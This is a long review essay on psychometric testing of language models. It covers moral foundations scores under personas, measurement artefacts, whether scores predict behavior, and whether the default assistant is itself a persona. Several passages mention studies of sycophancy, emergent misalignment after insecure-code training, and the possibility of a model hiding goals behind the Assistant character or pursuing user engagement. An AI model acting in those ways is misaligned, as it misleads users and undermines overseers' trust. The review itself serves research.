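Two of the personas came directly from moral foundations theory. The individualizing persona cares deeply that nobody suffers needlessly and that everyone is treated fairly. The binding persona values loyalty to family and community, and respect for institutions and traditions.

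Andersen and Dichas measured the effect by adding two differences: how much higher the binding foundations scored under the binding persona than under the individualizing one, and how much higher care and fairness scored under the individualizing persona than under the binding one. If one persona simply raised every rating by the same amount, the two differences would cancel and the measure would be zero.

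The result was 32.6 for Gemma 4 (2.7 points per item), 21.9 for Qwen3-14B and 20.0 for Qwen3-8B. Among the failing models, it was about 11.5 for NorMistral-11B, but only 1.8 for NorMistral-7B and 0.4 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The neutral Nordic persona reduced the passing models' squared distance from the Norwegian average by 44 to 77 percent, which means the distance itself fell by 25 to 52 percent. The 77 percent figure is for Qwen3-8B on the normal scale only, where its squared distance fell from 11.59 to 2.69.

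The persona describes an adult with slightly more education than average who belongs to a web panel and grew up in a Nordic welfare society. It also mentions "a moderate moral worldview" typical of the country's population, in Norwegian. The word "moderate" could pull ratings toward the middle of the scale. This alone can produce a distance of about 2.0, as with the imaginary respondent who answers 4 to everything.

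Another experiment in the study shows that a falling distance can be weak evidence of a change in values. Andersen and Dichas recorded Gemma 4's internal activity for a sentence about loyalty and one about betrayal, then subtracted a multiple of the difference while the model answered the questionnaire. This should have lowered its loyalty score, but the score rose by 1.0. The squared distance from the Norwegians' scores still fell from 5.42 to 1.87, because the model's five scores had moved closer together.

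### A persona that changed how the model read the scale

With no persona, Qwen3-8B's probability of passing the attention check was 99 percent on the normal scale but only about 30 percent on the reversed one. The Nordic persona raised the reversed-scale figure to about 98 percent. The model could tell the two check items apart on the normal scale, so its answers did depend on the questions. Without the persona, it apparently treated 6 as agreement even when 6 was labeled as disagreement.

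A before-and-after comparison is unreliable if the persona changes whether the model follows reversed answer labels. Suppose the model, without a persona, agrees with a statement about compassion but ignores the reversed labels and answers 5. The researchers convert that to 2, which counts as disagreement. With the persona, the model follows the labels and answers 2, which converts to 5. The care rating rises by three points, although the model agreed with the statement both times.

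Subtracting one score from another makes sense only if both measure the same thing, and on the reversed scale Qwen3-8B's "before" score did not measure agreement. The comparison on the normal scale avoids this particular error, but a researcher who used only the reversed scale would have reported a large persona effect on morality, when much of it was a change in how the model read the labels.

The persona ends by telling the model to answer "honestly and attentively", so the cause might be that instruction rather than the Nordic identity. Adding the instruction to the no-persona prompt would show whether it is enough on its own. The instruction was not enough for the three failing models, whose probabilities of passing were still only 17 to 33 percent with the full persona.

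### Are moral questionnaires reliable for models?

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, applied the standards that psychologists use for new tests. They gave 17 models the MFQ-30, a sexism questionnaire and a racism questionnaire, with no personas and five runs per model. They then repeated the tests with reworded items, with the answer options in reverse order, and with "Your answer?" in place of "Your answer:". They measured consistency as the share of answers that stayed the same.

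| Change to the MFQ-30 | Average consistency | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | 0.63 | 0.41 (Gemma 3 12B) | 0.85 (Centaur) |
| Reversed answer options | 0.58 | 0.40 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.72 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Different punctuation | 0.88 | 0.61 (Gemma 3 1B) | 0.97 (three models) |

Rewording can change the meaning slightly, so Jung and colleagues also gave both versions to 144 Americans. On the MFQ-30, every model's consistency was within the human range. But that range excluded only unusually low or high values, so a model within it could still be less consistent than most people. The researchers did not test people with reversed options but relied on earlier research that found little effect. The models did badly by that standard.

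The models ran at their default temperatures, so some answers would have changed even without reversing the options. The punctuation results help show how much of the change came from the reversal. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 67 percent of its answers when only the punctuation changed and 62 percent when the options were reversed, so reversal itself seems to have had little effect on it. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 97 and 47 percent. Consistency counts a change from 4 to 5 the same as one from 0 to 5, so it doesn't measure how far the foundation scores moved.

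Because a reliable test can still measure the wrong thing, Jung and colleagues checked whether scores on different tests were related as they are in people. Models that scored higher on authority tended to score higher on benevolent sexism, the belief that women need men's protection (a correlation of 0.43). Models that scored higher on fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). Both correlations are in the expected direction, but neither is statistically significant, which would require a correlation of about 0.48 with 17 models. The study also found that the models' MFQ scores did not match the advice they gave, so the scores may not predict behavior.

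### Cognitive phantoms

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, raised the deeper objection that a questionnaire may produce scores for a trait that a model does not have. They used two personality questionnaires rather than the MFQ, one measuring six broad traits, including honesty-humility, and the other measuring dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. They compared 365 British people with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, each of which filled in both questionnaires 401 times at temperatures between 0 and 1.

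Their method, factor analysis, finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. If a questionnaire measures extraversion, for example, people who say they like parties should also tend to say they start conversations, so those items should form a group. In the human answers to the first questionnaire, most items grouped roughly as the theory predicts. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made the analysis impossible for that model. The other two models' answers formed mostly arbitrary groups. In both, the largest group consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, on which agreeing lowers the score, so the wording of an item seems to have mattered more than its subject.

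GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but its cruelty scores had a correlation of 0.40 with honesty-humility, compared with −0.33 in people. Average scores alone would have hidden this difference, and the high cruelty score might have looked like a safety problem. Peereboom and colleagues conclude that such a score may be a "cognitive phantom" that describes nothing real.

The argument's main weakness is that it treats 401 runs of one model as if they were 401 people. Factor analysis needs differences between people, and one person filling in the same questionnaire 401 times would not provide them either. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge this. Jung and colleagues avoided factor analysis for the same reason and treated each model as one individual. Personas could supply the missing variation, and researchers could then check whether loyalty, authority and purity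 vary together across personas as they do among Norwegians. The result would depend partly on which personas they chose.

### Agreeing with everything

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* defines acquiescence as agreeing with statements regardless of their content, and cites an estimate that the effect is about 10 percent in people. The MFQ-30 has no reverse-scored items to counter it, and high agreement is one explanation for the raised scores Smith-Vaniz and colleagues found.

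Models differ in which answer they favor, however. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models lean strongly toward "yes" and others strongly toward "no". *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found that Llama 2 7B leaned slightly toward agreement and the 13B version leaned away from it. Random typos shifted the 7B model's answers more than wording that invites agreement did.

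One check would be to use statements that reject a foundation. A persona that really raises concern for purity should lower agreement with "Chastity is an outdated ideal". Another check is whether the foundations move in different directions, which the measure for the two theory-based personas tests.

### Giving the answer that looks good

A model might also give whichever answer makes the respondent look like a good person. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how much this can change the answers of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model answered as 50 personas with known personality profiles, once honestly and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, all nine models' scores moved in the flattering direction on all five personality traits.

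The researchers then arranged the same statements into 30 pairs, each containing two almost equally desirable statements, and asked the models which one described the persona better. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained statistically significant. Most models still reproduced the personas' assigned profiles acceptably, though less accurately than with ratings.

This shows how much models can make a persona look good when told to, not how much they do so unprompted. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found the bias without such an instruction, and found that it depended on how many questions the models saw. Giving the MFQ one item at a time may therefore reduce the bias.

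The same format could check moral foundations scores by making the persona choose between a care statement and an equally attractive loyalty statement. Desirability explains high default scores on care better than it explains persona shifts in general, because models also give unflattering answers in character. For instance, the toxic characters that GPT-4o played scored about 1 on care and fairness.

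### Refusals and reluctance

A persona can change a score by changing which items the model answers. Suppose a model with no persona rates four of six purity items 2 and refuses to answer the other two. When it plays a priest, it gives the same four ratings but also answers the other two, rating each 5. Its average purity score rises from 2.0 to 3.0.

Role-play does not always reduce refusals. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) used dilemmas about who should die in an accident. GPT-4o gave a valid answer 94 percent of the time with no persona and 97 percent as an older person. Llama 2's rate fell from 93 percent with no persona to 17 percent as a woman, 11 percent as a man and under 10 percent as a conservative or religious person. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that needless refusals depended mainly on the model, but that some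 personas, including Black, white and transgender ones, also made them more common.

Newer models refuse more selectively. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 would not answer as a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes, but it answered all 18 items under three other identities. No other model tested refused any of the four identities.

Researchers can check whether missing or invalid answers explain a shift by reporting the number of valid answers for each item and condition, and by comparing scores only on items that the model answered in both conditions.

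A model may also answer an item but avoid claiming feelings. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1 percent of the variation in scores. This dimension partly reflected how readily a model claimed inner experiences and partly how socially desirable its answers were. When told to answer as a typical human, the models gave more similar answers, especially on certain items, including some about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy.

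Any human persona might therefore raise ratings on MFQ-2 items that begin "It pains me", regardless of its values. A persona described only as human is a better baseline for a conservative persona than the model's default. If the two personas give the same care score, conservatism does not explain the change from the default.

### Reading the position of the digit

The order of the answer options can affect a model's answers more than the persona does. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) gave survey questions to a model with a liberal or a conservative persona and converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1. In the original order, the liberal persona averaged 0.48 and the conservative one 0.44. With the order flipped, the liberal persona averaged 0.26 and the conservative one 0.27. Flipping the order moved each average by about 0.2, while the two personas differed by at most 0.04.

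In an extreme case, models' apparent preferences come almost entirely from the order of the answer options. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) averaged answers over every possible order and found that base models chose almost evenly among the options.

Researchers can test whether order affects the scores by running the questionnaire in both directions, as Andersen and Dichas did, and counting a persona effect only if it appears in both. Costa and colleagues used only one direction, so their comparison of 15 models does not show how much of each profile, or of each model's susceptibility to personas, depends on the order.

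### Remembering the test

The MFQ-30 has been online since 2008, along with many articles about which groups score high on which moral foundations. A model told to be conservative could reproduce the published results for conservatives instead of working out how a conservative would answer. Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models' knowledge of the questionnaire in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*.

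The models mostly could not recite the questionnaire. When asked for an item by its number, they produced text with an average similarity of 0.17 to the real item, lower than the 0.30 similarity of a general description of the item's foundation. They filled in a missing keyword correctly 35 percent of the time, though GPT-5 did so 81 percent of the time. But they were very good at identifying which foundation an item measures, with an average F1 score of 0.95, compared with about 0.2 for guessing. When told to aim for a particular score on an item, they missed by 0.68 points on average, compared with 2.17 for random answers.

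Han and colleagues treat all of these results as evidence of contamination. The last two are weaker evidence than the first two, because a model that had never seen the questionnaire could still work out that a statement about chastity concerns purity. They do show that models could produce almost any profile on request.

Rewording the items guards against recall of the exact text, and Jung and colleagues' new versions were not online when the models were trained. But models could still draw on their knowledge of the research findings. To guard against that, researchers would need groups whose scores nobody has published. The Norwegian sample does not qualify, since its results came out in 2024.

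### What an artefact cannot easily explain

Defenders of the questionnaire could answer these objections with a shift that persists when the scale is reversed and the items are reworded. Suppose a conservative persona raises purity and lowers fairness under all these conditions. A tendency to agree would raise both foundations. A preference for certain digits would push the scores in opposite directions on the original and reversed scales, and memorized wording would not explain the shift on reworded items. Each explanation can account for part of the result, but only an unlikely combination would produce all of it.

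Existing evidence supports part of this reply. The Nordic persona brought Gemma 4's and Qwen3-14B's scores closer to Norwegians' scores when averaged over both scale directions. The theory-based personas changed the foundation scores in a way that a general tendency to agree with items cannot explain, but Andersen and Dichas report no reversed-scale results for them. Jung and colleagues reworded and reversed the items but did not use personas. No published MFQ study seems to have combined personas, reversed scales and reworded items.

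The size of a shift matters too. Reversing the scale moved Gemma 4's care ratings by about 0.6 points per item, and flipping the options in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* had an effect equivalent to about one point on the MFQ-30 scale. The theory-based personas moved the passing models by 1.7 to 2.7 points per item, more than effects of that size can explain. A persona effect of a few tenths of a point is much less secure if the researchers presented the scale in only one direction.

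A shift that passed every check would show that the model connects the persona with the meaning of the questions, but it might not come from the model's own values. A novelist who knows how a devout character would answer could pass the same checks without being devout.

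## Do persona-shifted scores predict what the model does?

Persona-shifted scores predict a model's choices mainly when the persona states a value and one of the choices clearly expresses it. They predict other behavior poorly. In the most thorough recent study, personas made models' self-descriptions more consistent but did not make their behavior match those descriptions.

People use moral profiles to guess how a model will act. But if a conservative persona raises a model's purity score and leaves its advice and decisions unchanged, the score describes only how the model fills in the questionnaire. A persona can also change the score and the behavior inconsistently, for example by raising the care score while making the model less generous.

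### Donations by GPT-3

Abdulhai and colleagues told DaVinci2 that someone from a nonprofit was trying to persuade it to donate. They took the nonprofit's side of the conversation from an existing set of dialogues about Save the Children. If the model was willing to give, they offered it five amounts from $10 to $250. They ran the conversation 20 times with each prompt, using the statements that had raised each foundation's score most and three political labels. The figures after ± are presumably standard deviations.

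| Prompt | Average donation |
|---|---|
| Loyalty statement | $144.87 ± 6.35 |
| Purity statement | $112.45 ± 14.91 |
| Fairness statement | $108.07 ± 17.15 |
| Authority statement | $97.71 ± 35.91 |
| "Liberal" label | $95.86 ± 7.61 |
| No added prompt | $92.66 ± 15.17 |
| Care statement | $88.09 ± 34.64 |
| "Moderate" label | $79.36 ± 10.43 |
| "Conservative" label | $23.93 ± 50.81 |

The model donated 39 percent less with the care statement ("You do not like to cause harm") than with the loyalty statement ("You would sacrifice yourself for your country"). Nearly all of this difference comes from the loyalty statement, which raised the average donation by $52. The care statement lowered it by less than $5, which could easily be chance with only 20 runs.

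The donations did not follow the scores in any obvious way. The care statement produced the smallest donations of the five foundation statements, although a model that puts care first should be generous to a children's charity. The conservative label cut donations by about three quarters, even though loyalty and authority, which conservatives value more than liberals do, went with larger donations. The "conservative" model refused to give anything in about seven runs out of ten. Its average implies that it gave about $80 in the others, so the label mainly affected whether it gave at all.

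Abdulhai and colleagues take the results as evidence that MFQ scores correlate with behavior on other tasks. But each prompt could have changed the scores and the donations separately. The loyalty statement mentions sacrifice, which might make a model generous whether or not it values loyalty. A better test would use several statements per foundation. If loyalty itself mattered, "You are a team player" should also increase donations, in proportion to its effect on the loyalty score.

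### Abstract principles and concrete judgments

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's MFQ-30 answers with their ratings of 68 short scenes, such as an athlete taking a shortcut to win a marathon. The models did both tasks in the same conversation, without a persona. The researchers ran 100 conversations with each model for each task order and got 189 usable results from GPT-4 and 158 from Claude.

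The researchers then tested whether the five foundation scores predicted how severely a model judged each kind of violation. The scores explained at most about 10 percent of the variation in the models' judgments, compared with 17 to 38 percent in people. People's score on each foundation also predicted their judgments of violations of that foundation. In Claude 2.1, the purity score predicted judgments of every kind of violation. In GPT-4, loyalty was the only foundation whose score clearly predicted judgments of its own violations.

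Nunes and colleagues call this mismatch hypocrisy, but like Peereboom and colleagues, they treated repeated runs of one model as if they were different people. If a model's care score is always about 4.5 and it always judges cruelty severely, both vary only slightly and at random between runs. The scores would then explain almost none of the variation in its judgments, even though the model never contradicted itself.

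Jung and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing 17 models. They asked the models for advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's underperformance to a manager, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favored the relevant foundation. The models' MFQ scores did not match their advice. This study is the closest thing to a later replication, and giving open-ended advice is more like ordinary use than rating scenes is.

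Differences between models may be too small for this kind of test, though. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models everyday dilemmas and measured how often each model chose each value. These rates correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models, which leaves little difference for a questionnaire to predict. Personas could create larger differences, but neither Nunes and colleagues nor Jung and colleagues used personas.

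### From moral values to political positions

In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) changed models' stated moral values and measured the effect on their political answers. They showed 12 models, including GPT-5.2, a set of questionnaire answers that either endorsed or rejected one foundation, and told each model that the answers described its own moral orientation. In another version, they told the model in one sentence that it strongly endorsed or rejected the foundation.

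The models then took the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 propositions to place respondents on two axes from −10 to 10. Positive numbers mean economically right-wing on one axis and socially authoritarian on the other. The table shows the models' average position when endorsing a foundation minus their average position when rejecting it.

| Foundation | Economic, from answers | Social, from answers | Economic, from sentence | Social, from sentence |
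|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 | −7.26 | −5.47 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 | −6.54 | −4.26 |
| Loyalty | 1.81 | 5.36 | 1.02 | 8.61 |
| Authority | 2.90 | 6.80 | 2.91 | 9.12 |
| Purity | 0.61 | 4.83 | 0.76 | 7.17 |

The directions of the shifts fit the research on liberals and conservatives. A general tendency to agree cannot explain them, because endorsing care and endorsing authority moved the models in opposite directions. The effect of endorsing authority was also consistent across models. In the version with questionnaire answers, it moved 11 of the 12 models toward the authoritarian end and left the other unchanged.

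These shifts compare two extremes, so they probably exaggerate how far a persona would move a model from its default. Very few people would reject every statement about care. Yuan and colleagues also surveyed 100 people, but compared them with the models only on two ethical theories, not on the foundations. People who endorsed utilitarianism, which judges actions by their overall benefit, were 0.8 points further right economically and 1.9 points more authoritarian than those who rejected it. The models shifted in the same directions, by 2.4 and 2.0 points, so they exaggerated the economic difference.

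The moral profile had a larger effect when it belonged to someone else. Authority shifted the social score by 6.80 when the model answered for itself, 7.53 when it predicted another person's answers, and 9.28 when it played a political strategist trying to attract a voter. The models may therefore be using what they know about which moral and political views go together. That knowledge lets scores on one questionnaire predict scores on another, but the study did not ask the models to make any decisions.

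### Stated values and chosen actions

Huang and colleagues tested models' choices, using ten broad values such as benevolence, security and achievement instead of moral foundations. They turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into questions with four possible actions, each expressing a different value. The values models endorsed on a questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with the values their choices expressed. For the 47 people in the analysis, the correlation was 0.41, so people also show a gap between their stated values and their choices.

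The researchers then gave four models a value and asked them to pick the action that best expressed it. The models chose correctly 88.7 percent of the time. When the researchers instead told the models to act as someone who strongly held the value, accuracy fell, most of all in Gemini 2.5 Pro, by an average of 3.9 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues describe this fall as resistance to role-play. But the models still chose the action that matched their persona about 85 percent of the time or more, compared with 25 percent for random choices. This is the best evidence that a persona can change choices in the intended direction. However, the task was fairly easy because GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, two of the four models tested, had written each option to express a particular value. The options in real decisions are rarely so clearly separated.

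Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology tested whether personas narrow the gap between a model's stated values and its recommended actions. Both used 616 scenarios. A model rated how strongly it agreed with a value, such as equality, in a given context. In a separate prompt, it chose among six actions ranging from strongly supporting that value to strongly opposing it.

*Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory* (Lekkerkerker, 2026) used 64 personas, one for each combination of high and low concern for six foundations. The table shows how many personas improved on the no-persona condition. A contradiction means agreeing with a value but choosing an action against it, or the reverse.

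| Model | Personas that reduced the average gap | Personas that reduced contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41 of 64 | 13 of 64 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 of 64 | 16 of 64 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 39 of 64 | 45 of 64 |

Personas reduced contradictions most often in Qwen, but Qwen also had the most room to improve because, without a persona, it contradicted itself in 480 of the 616 scenarios. All 16 personas that reduced Gemma's contradictions had high concern for care. These models have only about one to three billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the large models that most people use.

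*Exploring the value-action gap* (Lakerveld, 2026) tested larger open models, with up to 35 billion parameters, on 12 personas. Each persona was a list of ten attitudes, such as religiosity and national pride. Four were moderate, four were extreme, and four combined attitudes that usually do not go together, such as believing in God and finding abortion justifiable. The results for Qwen3.6 27B show how much the conclusion depends on whether the measure is the gap, which can range from 0 to 2, or the agreement rate, an F1 score from 0 to 1.

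| Persona | Average gap | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.642 | 0.688 |
| Moderate | 0.379 | 0.677 |
| Extreme | 0.491 | 0.803 |
| Mixed | 0.563 | 0.722 |

Moderate personas had the smallest gap partly because they gave answers near the middle of the scale. A model that somewhat agrees with a value (0.2) and chooses a mildly opposing action (−0.2) has a gap of only 0.4, although the action contradicts the value. A model that strongly agrees (1.0) and chooses a mildly supportive action (0.2) has a gap of 0.8 but no contradiction. Extreme personas often answered in this second way, which explains their high agreement rate.

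Mixed personas reduced the gap less, and in GPT-OSS 20B they widened it from 0.564 to 0.647. Lakerveld warns that models may have matched words in the persona, such as "obedient", to similar words in the scenarios. The thesis may also overstate the benefit of personas, because Lakerveld tried two ways of writing them and kept the one that reduced the gap more.

Neither thesis used the MFQ or checked whether people with these values would choose the same actions. That check matters because a persona can make a model's answers more consistent without making them more realistic.

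### Predicting specific behavior

Stronger studies measure behavior directly, though they use personality questionnaires instead of the MFQ. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models an agreeable persona and tested whether it made them more sycophantic. Each model answered a moral dilemma, then answered it again after being shown a user's conflicting opinion, and the study recorded whether the answer changed.

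The agreeable persona was easy to detect from the questionnaire but not from the model's behavior. An increase of one standard deviation in the agreeableness score multiplied the odds that the model had this persona by at least 37, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by at most 1.4. A persona with strong self-control had no reliable effect on how many risks the models took in a card game.

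One possible reason is that personality questionnaires are too general. Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behavior. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore also asked 11 models about the behavior itself, with statements such as "I intend to flip cards carefully". The table shows the correlations between these answers and what the models then did.

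| Behavior | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate conversations, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | no significant change |

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to these specific questions predicted the model's behavior about as well as people's intentions predict theirs. Broad personality traits predicted almost nothing, with correlations of at most 0.07. But for sycophancy, answering the questions had itself influenced the later behavior, and the link disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations.

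The researchers also gave the models 30 personas from the collection that Costa and colleagues used. Personas made the models' self-descriptions more consistent between conversations in 75 percent of the model-task combinations, but did not create a link between self-description and behavior in any model that lacked one. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clear positive link across conversations, and personas weakened it in both.

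The MFQ may have the same weakness as a personality questionnaire, since it asks about cruelty or chastity in general and not about a particular decision. But people's MFQ scores predict their judgments of moral scenes fairly well, so a model's scores could predict its behavior better on moral tasks than in card games.

### Which personas and tasks show a link?

The link between scores and behavior is clearest when the persona states a value outright and the task's options or propositions clearly express that value. Political labels also tend to change moral judgments and MFQ scores in related ways, but the donation experiment shows that this does not extend reliably to other decisions.

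Demographic personas can change a model's moral language without changing its verdicts. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, models judging Reddit disputes emphasized care more with female personas and authority more with male ones, but the persona's gender significantly changed the verdicts of only one model, GPT-4o.

Even when a persona is built from moral foundations scores, those scores may not predict its answers on a task that seems closely related. Among the virtual executives that Garzon-Vico and colleagues created, care scores did not correlate with willingness to kill one person to save several, although the two were related in people.

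No study in this area has given the same personas the MFQ in one conversation and moral decisions in another, and then checked whether differences in scores predict differences in decisions. *PersonaManifold* (2026) includes a way to write suitable questions. In one example, a neighbor's son plays loud music late at night, and the options include politely asking him to turn it down (care) and complaining to the landlord (authority). But the example labels leaving an anonymous note as fairness, which is debatable. Researchers would need to confirm that people who score higher on a foundation choose the option assigned to it.

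## Is the default assistant's profile a baseline or one persona among many?

The default assistant is one persona among many, but it is the one companies train chat models to adopt. Its moral foundations profile is a good reference point in experiments and gives a rough idea of how a chatbot behaves for most users. There is little evidence that the profile reveals values the model has apart from the personas it adopts.

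### Three meanings of "baseline"

A baseline is the run with which researchers compare the others. A run with no persona can serve as the baseline even if it isn't neutral, as long as it matches the other runs in everything except the persona. The choice of baseline still affects how researchers would describe a result. GPT-4.1 scores 0.98 on purity with no persona, and GPT-4.1 Nano scores 3.52. If both models scored 2.50 with the same persona, researchers would report a rise of about 1.5 points in GPT-4.1 and a fall of about 1.0 in Nano.

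"Baseline" can also mean the behavior users usually meet. Many people never give their chatbot a character, so the default seems the natural profile to report. Recent models keep closely to one character when they give advice. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* compared replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro with replies chosen by Reddit users, for 1,280 situations posted on the site. Another model sorted the replies into five types of adviser. It classed between 91.3 and 99.8 percent of each model's replies as those of a reassuring "Healer", compared with 46.2 percent of the human replies. When a different judge sorted the replies, the gap changed in size but not in direction.

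However, a consistent tone does not guarantee consistent moral ratings, and a profile measured through an API leaves out the product's system prompt. The default profile therefore only approximates what users encounter.

In its strongest sense, a "baseline" is the set of values a model holds whatever role it is playing. A person asked to fill in the questionnaire as "a typical conservative" also has their own views, and a researcher can get those by dropping the instruction. If models work the same way, removing the persona would reveal their own values. They may not, because the default assistant could itself be a persona.

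### The assistant as a character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot is always playing a part. A pre-trained model continues whatever text it receives. To turn it into a chatbot, a developer can put a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue before the user's message, so that the most plausible continuation is what such an assistant would write. Without the description, the model would continue the text as some other character rather than reveal a truer speaker.

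They also argue that the model does not settle on one character in advance, and illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. Unlike a person, who thinks of an object and sticks to it, a model only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits those answers.

A rating on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire could work like this too, with the model generating a 4 when asked instead of reporting a view it already had. Repeated answers mostly agree, but this is weak evidence against the argument because the low temperature in these tests could hide any variation. A better objection is that Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models that had not been trained with reinforcement learning, while current chat models have had a lot of it.

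In *The Persona Selection Model*, published on Anthropic's research blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They distinguish this character from the model that generates its words, much as a reader distinguishes a character from the author. It can therefore make sense to talk about the Assistant's values even if it makes no sense to talk about the model's.

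Several findings fit this account. One is emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code seems to shift the model toward the sort of character who would write such code. The same examples don't have this effect if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, presumably because writing it on request doesn't suggest malice. Models also sometimes describe themselves as human, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" while explaining why people crave sugar.

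The Assistant character mostly disappears outside the chat format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without marking it as a user's message, the model continued the text as if it were part of a programming file, which a pre-trained model might also do. This suggests that the values in a default profile belong to the character, and that no other set of values replaces them when the character is absent.

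An experiment by Marks and colleagues complicates this picture because it shows that post-training changed more than what the Assistant says in its own turn. They wrote a user message offering one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, stopped the text just before the result, and had the model continue it. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant calculating how to poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. It favored the more attractive task across 50 versions of the experiment, whereas the pre-trained model it was built from usually gave the two results about equal probability.

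Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behavior their account explains, and they describe a range of possibilities:

- The model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. The Assistant's values are then the only ones there are to measure.
- The model has a simple mechanism for switching between personas, which could serve an aim that none of them has, such as keeping users engaged. A profile of any single persona would miss that aim.
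- The model is an alien agent wearing the Assistant as a mask. Its goals might never appear in the Assistant's questionnaire answers.

The assistant character may also be incomplete. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), the blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2025 that post-training never coherently defines the assistant, so patterns from the training data fill in the rest. This could explain why default scores differ so much between models on some foundations. Companies have more reason to train a chatbot to avoid harm and treat people fairly than to give it views on chastity. Excluding Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose profile is unreliable, the default scores that Costa and colleagues measured span 1.1 points on fairness and 2.7 points on purity. The fairness range may be narrower partly because those scores are close to the maximum.

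*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues, more radically, that characters in a chat emerge from the interaction between the user and the model, and that these characters may be the right things to credit with minds. It compares chatting with a model to playing Dungeons & Dragons, where the players sustain their characters by keeping track of what each one thinks. On this view, a moral profile would belong to a character in a particular conversation, and a single questionnaire item in a new chat would give such a character little chance to form.

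### What sets the assistant apart

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that the default assistant has a special status among the many characters a model can play. The evidence comes from the internal activity of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers began with 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. They paired each prompt with 240 questions meant to bring out differences in character, such as one about people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Another model checked whether each response stayed in character. The researchers then averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes, across the responses that did. This gave one vector, or long list of numbers, for each role. They made a similar vector for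 the default assistant, using either no system prompt or a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

Next, they used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the role vectors differed most. The main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The researchers had left the default assistant out of this analysis, yet on a scale with the two most extreme roles at 0 and 1, it was only 0.03 from the consultant end. On the next nine directions, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end, so it was extreme only on the main one.

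Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as

a = d − (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ

where d is the default assistant's vector, rᵢ is the vector for role i, and N is the number of roles that the model fully played. How far a response's activations lie along this direction indicates how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

The subtraction alone would not show that the assistant is special, because researchers could subtract the average role from the pirate's vector in the same way to get a pirate axis. The stronger evidence is that principal component analysis produced a similar direction without using the default, and that moving a model's activations along the axis changes its behavior. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally still gave its name as Qwen. When the researchers pushed it away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade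 of experience. Pushing the models toward the assistant end made them less likely to comply with harmful requests that relied on an assigned persona.

The axis comes partly from pre-training. Lu and colleagues also applied it to two pre-trained models and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". When pushed toward the assistant end, these models more often described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant. Post-training seems to have built the assistant from helpful human characters already in the training text, as the persona selection model predicts.

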